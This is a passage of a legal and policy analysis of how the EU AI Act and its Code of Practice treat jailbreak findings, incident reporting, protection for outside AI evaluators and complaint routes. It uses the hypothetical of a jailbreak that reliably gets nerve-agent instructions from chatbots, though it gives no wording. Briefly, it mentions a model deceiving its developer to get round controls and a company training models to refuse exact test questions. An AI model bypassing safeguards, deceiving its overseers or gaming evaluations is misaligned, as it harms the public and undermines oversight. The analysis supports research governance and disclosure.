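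Whether a flaw is classified as a near miss matters less than it seems, because Measure 1.3 also requires signatories to review their Framework when their safeguards have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective. A jailbreak that spreads online meets that condition either way.

### The Model Report as an indirect route

The AI Office is more likely to hear about a flaw that has harmed no one through the Model Report. Under Measure 7.2, a signatory must justify in detail why a model's systemic risks are acceptable (safety engineers call such an argument a safety case) and describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Under Measure 7.6, it must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification.

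Suppose the researcher publishes a paper showing that the nerve-agent wording works 90 times in 100, but leaves the wording out. The company has to take several steps before the AI Office can learn of the flaw through this route.

The provider must first notice the paper. Post-market monitoring is partly meant to show when a Model Report needs updating, but companies differ in how they gather information from outside. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found that six explicitly described reporting channels and eight described bug bounties, although companies may do more than their frameworks mention.

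The company must then decide whether the jailbreak materially undermines its justification, which depends on what the justification was. If the company argued that its model was not capable enough to help anyone with chemical weapons, a jailbreak that produces accurate instructions would refute that argument, but one that produces vague or wrong instructions would not affect it. If the company admitted that the model was capable and relied on its refusals, a wording that works 90 times in 100 seriously undermines the justification.

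The company might still answer that it had allowed for this in its justification, which Measure 4.1 requires to include a safety margin that takes account of possible circumvention of safeguards. It could say that it expected some jailbreaks and that other defences, such as monitoring accounts, would catch the people using them. This is the best argument against an update, and in some cases it will be right. It is less convincing when the jailbreak is more reliable or takes less skill.

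The conditions the company listed in advance could settle the matter. If it wrote that its justification would fail once a jailbreak reliably produced weapons instructions, the researcher's paper would clearly trigger an update. Companies write these conditions themselves, so they have some reason to keep them vague, but the AI Office reads every Model Report and could ask for more precise conditions.

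The company must then do a full assessment of the model's systemic risks, because Measure 1.2 requires one whenever there are grounds for an update. It need not repeat the parts that are still appropriate, but the work is still expensive, which gives the company another reason to conclude that the jailbreak was not material.

The deadline applies only at that point. The signatory should complete the update within "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds, and must give the AI Office access within five business days of a "confirmed" update. An update is confirmed once it has the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require. The five-day limit is firm, but it starts when the company chooses to sign off, and the Code doesn't define a reasonable time. When a delay would help get a model onto the market, a signatory acting in good faith can send an interim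 report and deliver the full update up to 15 business days late.

A separate rule requires updated reports at least every six months for a company's most capable models. It may not require a company to report a flaw that has harmed no one, because the company can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities (behavioural tendencies) and affordances (what its setting allows it to do) have not changed. A jailbreak reveals a weakness that was already there, so a company could argue that the model has not changed.

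Any update sent to the AI Office must include a changelog explaining how and why the report changed, so the company would have to mention the jailbreak. The company gives the AI Office an unredacted version, subject to national security laws, but outsiders cannot tell whether a jailbreak has ever led to an update.

If a model depends heavily on refusals, the researcher's paper should in principle lead the company to update its report. In practice the company makes every decision in that process, and the AI Office would struggle to spot an error at any step. A company that fixes the jailbreak within a day may be especially tempted not to update the report. Under the wording of Measure 7.6 it still should, because it had grounds to doubt its justification, even if briefly.

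Providers that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, have not promised to produce or update Model Reports in this form, so this route may not exist for their models.

### Four findings compared

Four findings about one signatory's models illustrate the differences. An outside researcher writes to the company about each one.

| Finding | Whom the company must tell | By when | Does the finder hear back? |
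|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak nobody has misused | Nobody, unless it materially undermines the Model Report's justification; then the AI Office | A reasonable time for the update, plus five business days after approval | No promise |
| The same jailbreak after an attack on a hospital | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 10 days for a death; 2 days for irreversible disruption | No promise |
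| A bug exposing the model's weights | Nobody under Commitment 9 while it is unused; probably the AI Office once an unauthorised person has opened or copied them | 5 days after the company learns of the breach | No promise, although a security channel should exist |
| Systematically wrong medical advice | Nobody, until the company suspects that it has seriously harmed someone; then the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 15 days, or 10 for a death | No promise |

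No incident deadline applies to the nerve-agent wording as the researcher first found it, because no one had yet used the jailbreak. Whether the company must report it depends on the company's judgement about its Model Report.

In the second case, an attacker uses the wording to make the agent and releases it in a hospital, killing two patients and contaminating a ward. The deaths alone require a report within ten days. The hospital would probably count as critical infrastructure, because the definition covers facilities necessary for an essential service, and the Commission's draft lists contamination of air, soil or water among its signs of irreversible disruption. If the company suspects that the disruption is serious and irreversible, it must report within two days. The draft guidance for high-risk systems advises companies to send an initial report when they are unsure whether a disruption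 is irreversible, which seems the safer course here too. Before the attack, the company had no fixed deadline for reporting the same flaw.

An attack on the hospital's computers could be harder to classify. If a different jailbreak helped criminals encrypt the hospital's files, and the staff restored everything from backups within a week, the disruption would be serious but perhaps not irreversible. It would be irreversible if patient records were lost and nobody could reconstruct them. The five-day deadline for cyberattacks might apply in either case, though it is unclear whether that category extends the Act's definition.

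If a researcher finds that a misconfigured server lets anyone download the files that make up a model, but nobody has used the bug, the company has a vulnerability and not a breach. It has no duty to report an incident, though it should have a secure channel for receiving the researcher's report. But the Code's glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" of the weights from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. If the researcher opens one of the files to check that the bug is real, that access might be a breach that the company must report within five days. If the researcher reports the open server without touching the files, the AI Office will have no record of the flaw. A harmless check is presumably not a "serious" breach, but the Code does not make this clear.

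The medical advice could be the most harmful of the four findings, yet it has the weakest reporting duty. Suppose a doctor shows that a model consistently recommends doses that are too high for children when asked in Polish. Some children may already have gone to hospital because of it. The Commission's draft treats a condition that requires hospital treatment as serious harm, even if the cause is indirect. The company's 15 days to report would begin once it suspected, with reasonable likelihood, that its model had contributed to such a case. But families and hospitals may not mention the chatbot, and the company may see only a parent's ordinary question and a confident reply.

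Sidhu and colleagues ask how to count harm that one model causes across many people, and whether repeated failures are one incident or many. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in running services, which monitors should detect more easily than bad medical advice, so human reports are probably even more important for the doctor's finding.

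Worse advice for speakers of one language could also require a report within 15 days if it infringes EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The Act does not require such an infringement to be "serious", but the Commission's draft covers only significant, large-scale interference with Charter rights. One of its examples is a credit-scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region. A company could argue that uneven quality is different from exclusion. The doctor's statistics would help establish scale and significance, since they could show how many people the flaw affects and how dangerous the errors are.

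None of the four finders has a right to know what the company did. After the hospital attack, the company might send the AI Office a dozen reports about a jailbreak without telling the researcher who discovered it.

### Wider definitions, and what guidance could settle

Several proposals would bring events that caused no harm into incident reporting. Sidhu and colleagues divide existing definitions of an incident into those that require actual harm, such as the AI Act's and the OECD's, and those that include potential harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts "near harm" events. Dixon and Frase, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, go furthest and would make reporting compulsory for near misses and for incidents of any severity.

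Sidhu and colleagues weigh the extra burden of wider reporting against the chance that it would reveal harms that look insignificant individually but are severe in total, as with the doctor's finding. They treat the right scope of mandatory reporting as an open problem.

Extending the reporting duty to near misses would achieve less for outside researchers than it appears to, because a successful test in a researcher's own account may not count as a near miss. Extending it to hazards would cover such a test, but also almost every flaw in every model, and the AI Office could not handle that many reports.

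California's law on frontier models, SB 53, is more selective. It requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", normally within 15 days. Three involve actual harm. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition. Neither state's law would cover the nerve-agent jailbreak, because there a person, not the model, gets round the controls. California also counts stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, which is narrower than the Code's five-day category.

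Potential harm can already trigger a reporting duty under EU law. The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires essential and important organisations to report an incident that is "capable of causing" severe disruption to their services. The incident must still have occurred, so the directive is a better precedent for reporting near misses than for reporting flaws.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which compares national rules, assesses separately whether a jurisdiction legally requires AI incidents to be reported and whether its reporting explicitly covers near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks. The EU clearly has a reporting requirement. Its coverage of near misses and precursors is much weaker, because the Act omits them and the Code mentions near misses mainly as something for companies to consider.

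If legislators wanted to change this, adding a short list of extra events to Article 55 would be better than rewriting the definition in Article 3(49). Article 73 relies on the same definition, so rewriting it would also affect companies that make medical or recruitment software. One entry on the list might be a reproducible way to bypass the safeguards against one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. That would cover the nerve-agent jailbreak but not the medical advice. Jailbreaks are fairly easy to find, so even this narrow entry could generate many reports and would need a threshold for reliability and severity.

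The AI Office could clarify several points without an amendment. Signatories have agreed in one of the Code's recitals to read the Safety and Security chapter in line with any AI Office guidance on the Act. Guidance on Article 55 could state whether a cybersecurity breach is reportable if it has caused none of the four harms, and whether a researcher's harmless check of exposed files is a breach. It could also confirm that a credible message from an outsider is enough to make a company "aware" of its model's involvement.

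The most useful guidance on flaws that have harmed no one would concern Measure 7.6. The AI Office could explain that a reliable jailbreak for weapons instructions normally undermines a justification that relies on the model's refusals, and that a reasonable time for the update is, for example, 30 days. The nerve-agent wording would still not be a serious incident, because guidance cannot remove Article 3(49)'s requirement of harm. But the company would have a deadline for telling the AI Office about it, and would have to explain why if it thought its other defences were sufficient.

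## Which researchers are protected when they test a model

A company that receives the nerve-agent wording might fix its model and thank the researcher. It might also close the researcher's account or threaten to sue, since the researcher deliberately got the model to do what the company forbids. Signatories of the Code promise in Measure 3.5 not to retaliate against some testers, but the text of the measure leaves room for argument about which ones.

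### What signatories offer evaluators

For each systemic risk, signatories give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version of the model on the market;
- that version's chains of thought, if available;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, with its chains of thought if available.

The version with the fewest safeguards may be a "helpful-only" model, which OpenAI defines as one that answers any request, even a harmful one (*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, 2025). The nerve-agent researcher could compare its instructions with those from the jailbroken public version. If the helpful-only model's instructions were no better, the jailbreak would have defeated the safeguards completely, but if they were much better, the safeguards would still be partly working. A customer with an ordinary account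 cannot make this comparison.

The Code (Samwald et al.) leaves the arrangements largely to each company. A company may provide access through an API, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the model's parameters. It may also give fewer evaluators access to the version without safeguards and select them by stricter criteria. The Code does not specify how many evaluators are adequate, but each signatory must publish its criteria for assessing applications.

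Signatories may use the evaluators' results only to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and they may not train models on the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without permission. Otherwise a company could train its model to refuse the exact test questions without fixing the weakness, and the next round of tests would overstate the model's safety.

Signatories promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against the evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. The Code does not define these words, but they presumably cover lawsuits and account bans.

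### The conditions on the promise

The promise holds as long as the evaluators meet five conditions:

1. They do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability, unless the company expressly permits it.
2. They do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive or confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they do access such data, they collect only what is necessary, do not pass it on, and delete it as soon as the law allows.
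3. They do not intentionally do anything with their access that seriously endangers the public.
4. They do not use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others in the supply chain. Disclosure under policies and timelines agreed in advance does not count as a threat.
5. They follow the company's public procedure for responsible vulnerability disclosure.

Security researchers will find most of this familiar. Entering one prompt a hundred times does not bring down a chatbot, and a researcher testing a model on nerve agents is not looking for other customers' data.

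The public safety condition is harder. Nerve-agent instructions in a private account endanger nobody unless the researcher shares or loses them, but a company could argue that producing them is already a risk. It is also unclear whether "intentionally" requires the evaluator to intend the danger or only the activity. An evaluator whom the company admitted to test for chemical weapons risks can credibly reply that the company knew what the questions would be about, but a researcher unknown to the company cannot.

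Under the disclosure procedure's one compulsory term, the company may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) from the day it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is "exceptionally necessary". The Code's example is a disclosure that would materially increase systemic risk, and a working method for getting nerve-agent instructions from a model fits it closely. A longer delay may well be justified in that case, but the Code sets no upper limit on it and gives nobody outside the company a say in the decision. The researcher could avoid most of the problem by publishing the method's success rate without its wording.

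A jailbreak that works on four companies' models may fall under four procedures. If one company agreed to publication after two weeks and another invoked the exception, a paper about the flaw would comply with the first company's procedure but breach the second's, and the Code has no rule for resolving the conflict.

### Selected evaluators or any independent tester

The Code does not specify whether the promise covers only evaluators the company has selected or also people who test its models uninvited. One might approach this question the way the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a different part of the Code, on who manages risk inside a company. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text, the purpose, and general principles of EU law, including *effet utile*, the principle that a provision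 should have practical effect.

The ordinary meaning of "independent external" gives some support for protecting uninvited researchers. The glossary defines the term as a natural or legal person who does not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or through its management, and who is otherwise free from its control. The definition does not mention selection. A university researcher with four paid accounts and a doctor in Poland both fit it easily. On the broad reading, anyone who fits the definition and meets the five conditions is protected from retaliation.

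But the glossary defines only the adjectives. It has no entry for "evaluator", and it describes a model evaluation as a technique for assessing systemic risk. That covers someone testing for nerve-agent instructions, but even the broad reading might leave out the doctor who finds that a model gives worse advice in Polish, unless worse medical advice counts as a systemic risk. The doctor's finding could affect far more people.

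The surrounding text favours the narrow reading. Signatories promise not to retaliate against "the independent external evaluators" two paragraphs after they promise such evaluators access and one paragraph after they promise to publish criteria for choosing them, so the phrase most naturally means the people the company has chosen. The public safety condition refers to "their access", which sounds like access the company has granted. Elsewhere in the same measure, the drafters used a broader term, "independent researchers", for people whose studies a company might support, but they did not use it here. The *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, makes a similar division, with independent external assessors under their own heading beside monitoring methods.

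Supporters of the broad reading can answer some of these objections. "Their access" could mean an ordinary account, and a ban on disrupting the service makes most sense for people who use the same service as everyone else. The requirement to make the procedure public also suggests a wider audience, since a company could send it privately if it were only for a few chosen evaluators.

Signatories interpret every measure in light of the Code's purpose, and that purpose is the best argument for the broad reading. A researcher who expects a ban may not look for flaws or may not report them. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, made the general case for outside testers at a Princeton CITP workshop on third-party evaluation. She argued that companies that write and grade their own tests can produce biased results, and that third parties can be more independent and test more broadly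 and deeply.

However, the same purpose supports banning people who ask for nerve-agent instructions. Companies monitor accounts to help prevent misuse, and their software cannot distinguish an unknown researcher from a poisoner, since both enter the same words. A company can exempt a selected evaluator's account in advance, but it could protect an uninvited researcher only after a ban, by restoring the account once the researcher had explained the test.

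The narrow reading is therefore better, but not by much. It does not make the promise empty, so *effet utile* adds little to the argument for the broad reading. The nerve-agent researcher would be prudent to apply to each company before testing, but this may not work because the Code sets no deadline for answering applications and provides no appeal against a refusal.

The AI Office could resolve the question through guidance. It could, for example, treat researchers as evaluators from the moment they report a finding under the company's procedure, and ask companies to reverse any automatic ban when they receive a credible report. That would protect researchers who report flaws while still letting companies block suspicious accounts.

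### Models exempt from outside access

Signatories do not have to give evaluators access to a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" for the risk in question when compared with a "safe reference model". The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or the company must have fully assessed it, found its risks acceptable and sent the AI Office its Model Report. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The Code assumes that a company knows a model well if it built it.

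The company may then exempt the new model if:

- it foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences;
- it knows of no difference, for example in safeguards, that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

The exemption makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that evaluators have already examined. But an older reference model may never have had an outside evaluation, because its release date alone can satisfy the requirement on assessment. Benchmarks also mostly measure what a model can do, while a jailbreak depends on how easily its safeguards can be bypassed. If the new model has the same knowledge of chemistry but refuses less reliably, the company will lose the exemption only if it knows about the difference or has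 some other reason for concern. The exemption also removes the access that outside evaluators might have used to find the problem.

A report from an uninvited researcher can help by giving the company reasonable grounds to doubt one of the two models. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or apply the full Code to the model it had exempted.

The exemption concerns access and does not mention retaliation. On the broad reading, the promise not to retaliate would still protect outsiders who test an exempt model. On the narrow reading, it protects nobody if the company has selected no evaluators for that model.

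### Testing before release

Appendix 3.5, unlike Measure 3.5, covers the evaluations that signatories carry out as part of a full risk assessment, mainly before a model goes on the market. Besides running their own tests, signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators test the model, unless it is similarly safe or safer or they cannot find anyone suitable. They must search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. If they find nobody, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

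These evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models, and proper information security. If they need commercially confidential information, they must agree to protect it. They may receive much deeper access, including to the numerical activity inside the model as it works. They should also have enough time, and the Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests. In mid-2025, before the Act's duties applied, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers for the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before release. One answered more than three weeks and another more than two.

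| | Before release (Appendix 3.5) | After release (Measure 3.5) | Ordinary account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Qualified evaluators the company appoints | Applicants who meet the company's published criteria | Anyone who accepts the terms of service |
| Access | Whatever the tests require, including internal data where appropriate | The released version, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards | The released version with its safeguards |
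| Publication | Evaluators control their findings, within confidentiality agreements | Normally no more than 30 business days' delay | No rule in the Code |
| Promise not to retaliate | None in the appendix, though Measure 3.5 may extend to these evaluators | Yes, on five conditions | Only on the broad reading |

The evaluators with the deepest access therefore have the least certain right to publish. This is partly unavoidable, because a company will not show outsiders an unreleased model if they can write about it immediately. Signatories must still include any available reports from these evaluators in the Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows, so the AI Office may read findings that the public never sees.

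### What signatories have published

OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with pre-release assessors. The assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and under one extract they may publish non-commercial research only with OpenAI's prior written approval. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after such a review. Another extract lifts the duty of confidentiality for non-commercial research on versions that OpenAI has released to the public.

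The extracts set no deadline for OpenAI's approval. Applying the same terms to evaluators of released models would conflict with the 30-day rule. But the extracts concern testing before release, so they are not evidence that OpenAI has broken its promise.

OpenAI also offers to pay all its assessors, although some decline, and it promises that payment never depends on the result. Payment makes their independence harder to judge. A single fee does not necessarily create the financial dependence that the glossary rules out, but a small non-profit that earned half its income from one developer would probably not qualify as independent. The nerve-agent researcher, who pays for all four accounts, is more clearly independent than many professional evaluators.

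Measure 3.5 does not specify where signatories should publish their selection criteria or provide for a central list. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists consultation with external experts and monitoring after release among the sources for its risk analysis. But a company can consult experts it has picked privately, so this does not show how someone new could apply.

Disclosure procedures are easier to find, because companies had them before the Code. In answers that the OECD published, Anthropic refers readers to its Transparency Hub for its vulnerability reporting, incident reporting and bug bounties. A company can have such a procedure and still forbid the testing in its terms of service. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 barred users from deliberately bypassing its safeguards to get harmful output, including by jailbreaking, without its prior authorisation. Its public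 programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks presumably gives that authorisation for the model it covers, but the programme does not cover the nerve-agent wording.

Such a rule gives a company the grounds it needs to remove people who really want the nerve agent. But an uninvited researcher breaks the rule before finding anything to report. Under the narrow reading, the company could then accept the report, fix the model and still close the researcher's account without breaking its promise under the Code.

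### From the 2024 call for a safe harbour to the Code

Researchers had described this problem before drafting of the Code began. In March 2024 Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and others published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and hundreds of people signed an open letter in support. They asked AI companies for a legal and a technical safe harbour for good-faith research that follows vulnerability disclosure rules.

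They recognised that companies cannot easily tell researchers from people with bad intentions. Among other things, they suggested that companies let independent bodies, such as universities or non-profits, vouch for researchers, and that companies provide a transparent way to appeal against a suspension. Either would have let a company keep its automatic bans and correct its mistakes.

The 2025 proposal for flaw reporting took up the idea of protecting researchers who test AI models. The Knight Institute had long sought similar protection for people who study social media platforms.

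The Code adopts part of this. Signatories promise not to retaliate by legal or technical means, they protect publication as well as testing, and they accept a normal limit on how long they can delay a paper. These commitments help evaluators who have access. The main difference is who decides which researchers are legitimate. Under the 2024 proposal, researchers were legitimate if they acted in good faith and followed public rules, with an independent body or an appeal for doubtful cases. Under the more natural reading of Measure 3.5, the company decides in advance. This puts critics at a disadvantage, because a company can reject someone whose last paper embarrassed it if its published criteria allow that.

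### The limits of a company's promise

Even the broad reading would leave researchers exposed. Meta and other non-signatories have promised nothing under the Code, so a researcher who tests their models depends on those companies' policies and on general law. A researcher may also be unable to enforce a signatory's promise in court, because the researcher is not a party to the Code and the company's terms of service are a separate contract. A researcher who is sued could argue that the company had publicly promised not to bring such a lawsuit, but the weight of that argument would depend on national law. The AI Office could treat the lawsuit as a sign that the company was not following the Code.

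Separately, the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to make it a crime to intentionally access a system without right by getting past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Access is "without right" if the owner has not authorised it or national law does not permit it. A company's permission can therefore affect whether access is a crime, but a promise not to retaliate is not quite permission. Depending on the country, a prosecutor may also be able to act without a complaint from the company.

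The directive is less of a threat to ordinary jailbreakers than it sounds. Under one of its recitals, breaking a user policy or terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if that is the only reason the access was unauthorised. The nerve-agent researcher used paid accounts and typed questions into a chat window, so the clearest breach is of the company's rules. A prosecutor could argue that a model's safeguards are a security measure, but the researcher did not get into any part of the system that was closed to customers. However, the directive sets only minimum rules, and a member state may have stricter ones.

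The legal position is different for someone who finds a misconfigured server and opens the files containing a model's weights, because that data was never open to customers. The case might depend on whether a server with no working access controls counts as having a security measure to bypass. If the server belongs to a cloud company, the AI developer's consent may not be enough.

Copyright raises similar difficulties. EU law lets a person who has the right to use a copy of a computer program observe, study and test how it works. This right fits downloadable models better than chatbots, because a chatbot's user never has a copy. Other people's copyright can also be an obstacle. If a researcher publishes a transcript to show that a prompt makes a model reproduce long passages of a novel, the novelist or publisher might object. An AI company's promise not to sue cannot bind them, although national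 exceptions for quotation or research may help.

### The AI Office's work on evaluators in 2026

Until August 2026, the Commission could access companies' models only with their consent. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that OpenAI had granted access while the Commission was still waiting for access to Anthropic's Mythos. A spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, promised that the Commission would get access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began. The Commission can now evaluate models under Article 92 and may appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. The AI Office can use this power to check a researcher's claim, but researchers cannot require it to do so.

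Most of the AI Office's published work on outside testing has concerned evaluators whom providers hire. Its Network of Evaluators grew out of workshops in December 2024 and April 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that the network's peer reviews would inform an implementing act on model evaluations. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to discuss the qualifications and independence that evaluators should have. The call referred to "organisations", while the Code's glossary also allows individuals.

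Experts from 19 organisations attended the workshop on 15 July, where the AI Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, participants suggested clarifications and commented on the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office has since published its current views, which it may change as the field develops.

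A common score could help researchers, because a company would find it harder to reject a well-qualified critic without explanation. It could also harm people who work alone, since an academic may be fully independent and know a lot about jailbreaks but lack a specialist firm's formal security protocols. If companies used the same score for testing after release, the researcher with four paid accounts might be less likely to qualify. Measure 3.5 lets companies set easier criteria for the released version than for the version without safeguards, and the AI Office could encourage them to do so.

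Two days after the workshop, the AI Office and the signatories' taskforce discussed how information about models' real-world use and behaviour could support post-market monitoring, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Outside researchers could supply some of that information.

Some proposals for 2027 would give evaluators far more access. In an "embedded evaluation", outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period, with access much like an employee's. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier labs, according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026). Martino Lena argues that access is only a first step, because companies also decide what counts as safe, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes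 a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them.

The AI Office plans a workshop on embedded evaluations for January 2027. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November, the Office asks what publication rights embedded evaluators should have, and on what grounds and for how long a company might redact or delay a report. Measure 3.5 allows a longer delay where "exceptionally necessary", which leaves almost the same questions open. If the AI Office settles on a maximum delay for evaluators who work inside a company, it will be hard to justify a longer one for outside researchers.

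## Whether a researcher can report directly to a public authority

If one of the four companies ignores a report of the nerve-agent wording, the researcher may want to tell a regulator instead. The AI Act lets several kinds of people send information to a public authority, but each route is open only to certain people or covers only certain rules. The Code adds little, because it only requires signatories to point third parties to the AI Office's reporting channels "if available".

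### Complaints about AI systems

Article 85 looks like the most promising route. Its current text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets any person or organisation with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale. Complainants need no professional tie to the company, according to *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a notice from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

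Market surveillance authorities are usually national bodies that supervise AI systems. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so a national authority that received a complaint about a breach of Article 55 could not enforce that article. It could ask the Commission to act, but only where this was necessary and proportionate to help with the authority's own tasks.

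For many chatbots, the relevant authority is now the AI Office. The European Union's Digital Omnibus gave it exclusive competence over most AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all fit this description. The AI Office receives complaints about such systems through the European Commission's online form, the *AI Act Complaint Tool*. Complainants must identify themselves, name the country where the incident occurred and describe the alleged infringement in detail.

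The Commission tells people not to use the form for infringements of Articles 53 to 55. The researcher can therefore complain about a chatbot as a product, but not about the provider's failure to mitigate the underlying model's systemic risks. A general chatbot must avoid the practices that Article 5 bans and meet certain transparency duties, such as making clear that users are talking to a machine. A chatbot that explains a nerve agent after a jailbreak breaks none of these rules, and the Polish medical advice would not normally break them either. If a company sold a medical device built on the model, the doctor could eventually complain to a national authority, but the high-risk rules for such products apply only from August 2028.

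The form does suit a jailbreak that produces intimate images of real people. If a company left such a jailbreak unfixed after someone reported it, a researcher could argue that the product lacked the safeguards that Article 5 now requires. Testing for this flaw is legally risky, however, because the amended article also bans people from using an AI system professionally to make such images without the consent of the person shown. The recital that mentions red teaming concerns only child sexual abuse material, and there the defence depends on national law. A researcher who made a nude image from a stranger's photograph to prove the flaw could break the same article as the company. Researchers could avoid that problem by using photographs of themselves.

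The complainant gets a reference number after submitting the form. The AI Office treats the complaint confidentially, tells the complainant if the complaint falls outside its remit, and may pass it to a national authority with the complainant's consent. Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office can use its powers after a complaint even before it opens a formal investigation. But Article 85 requires authorities only to take complaints into account, and the complainant has no right to a decision.

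A national authority has a stronger right to a response than a researcher does. If it has good reason to suspect an infringement and asks the AI Office to look into it, the AI Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it decides not to act. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) comments on the Commission's draft of more detailed rules for these proceedings. The Omnibus authorises such rules mainly to settle time limits and companies' access to the file, so they are unlikely to give complainants a right to a reply.

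### Complaints by companies that build on a model

The European Commission has opened a separate channel under Article 89(2) for downstream providers, meaning companies that build an AI system on somebody else's model, to complain about alleged infringements of Articles 53 to 55. Its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks them to email a signed form, explain why they qualify and give enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged infringement.

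A person with four paid accounts is a user and does not qualify. The researcher's university might qualify if it ran a student chatbot on one of the four models, because an organisation that puts an AI system into service under its own name can be a provider. It could then complain about the company behind that model, but it would need a similar link to each of the other three companies to complain about them.

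A complaint must allege an infringement, and one jailbreak does not prove that a provider has failed to mitigate systemic risk. The university would have a better case if it could show that the company knew about the wording and did nothing. It would also be making a lasting, named accusation against its own supplier. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing a file, and that the company concerned can see the file when it defends itself.

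### Whistleblowers and people connected to a provider

The AI Office's whistleblower tool, which opened in November 2025, accepts anonymous reports about model providers. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, it is for people "professionally connected" to providers of general-purpose models or of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among them. Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language, attach documents, and use a secure inbox to answer questions and follow their report's progress without giving their names.

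According to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, the AI Office welcomes reports through the tool about internal practices that may violate the Act and other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. A provider's failure to act on a jailbreak report could fit that description. But the person reporting must have a connection to the provider, and an external researcher may have difficulty meeting that requirement.

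Article 87 separately applies Directive 2019/1937, the EU's whistleblower law, to reports of infringements of the AI Act. This protection began on 2 August 2026, the date given in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). The directive prohibits retaliation against people who learn of a breach in a "work-related context", meaning through work activities in which they could face retaliation for reporting it.

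A university researcher whose job is testing models gets the information through work. But the retaliation they might fear is a closed account or a lawsuit from a company that does not employ or pay them, which probably falls outside the definition. The argument for protection would be stronger if the company funded the researcher's laboratory and could withdraw the money. A doctor who notices bad advice while trying a public chatbot at home has almost no argument.

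An evaluator hired by a provider to test an unreleased model is in a much better position. The directive covers contractors and protects people who break a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believe they must do so to reveal a breach of the law. An evaluator who needs the company's written approval to publish could still tell the AI Office that the company had misrepresented the test results in its Model Report. The protection depends on a suspected breach, so an evaluator who found a jailbreak before release and saw the company fix it would have no breach to report.

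### How a finding could reach the scientific panel

The most realistic formal route for the nerve-agent wording is through the Scientific Panel. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the top tier. The second ground could help with any of the four models whose provider has not notified the Commission and so has not accepted the duties of Article 55.

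According to the European Commission's *AI Act Scientific Panel*, most of the panel's 60 members work in academia, and members serve renewable two-year terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is chair and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Several members know the researcher's problem well, including Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, who helped lead the drafting of the Code, and Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the 2026 article on jailbreak disclosure.

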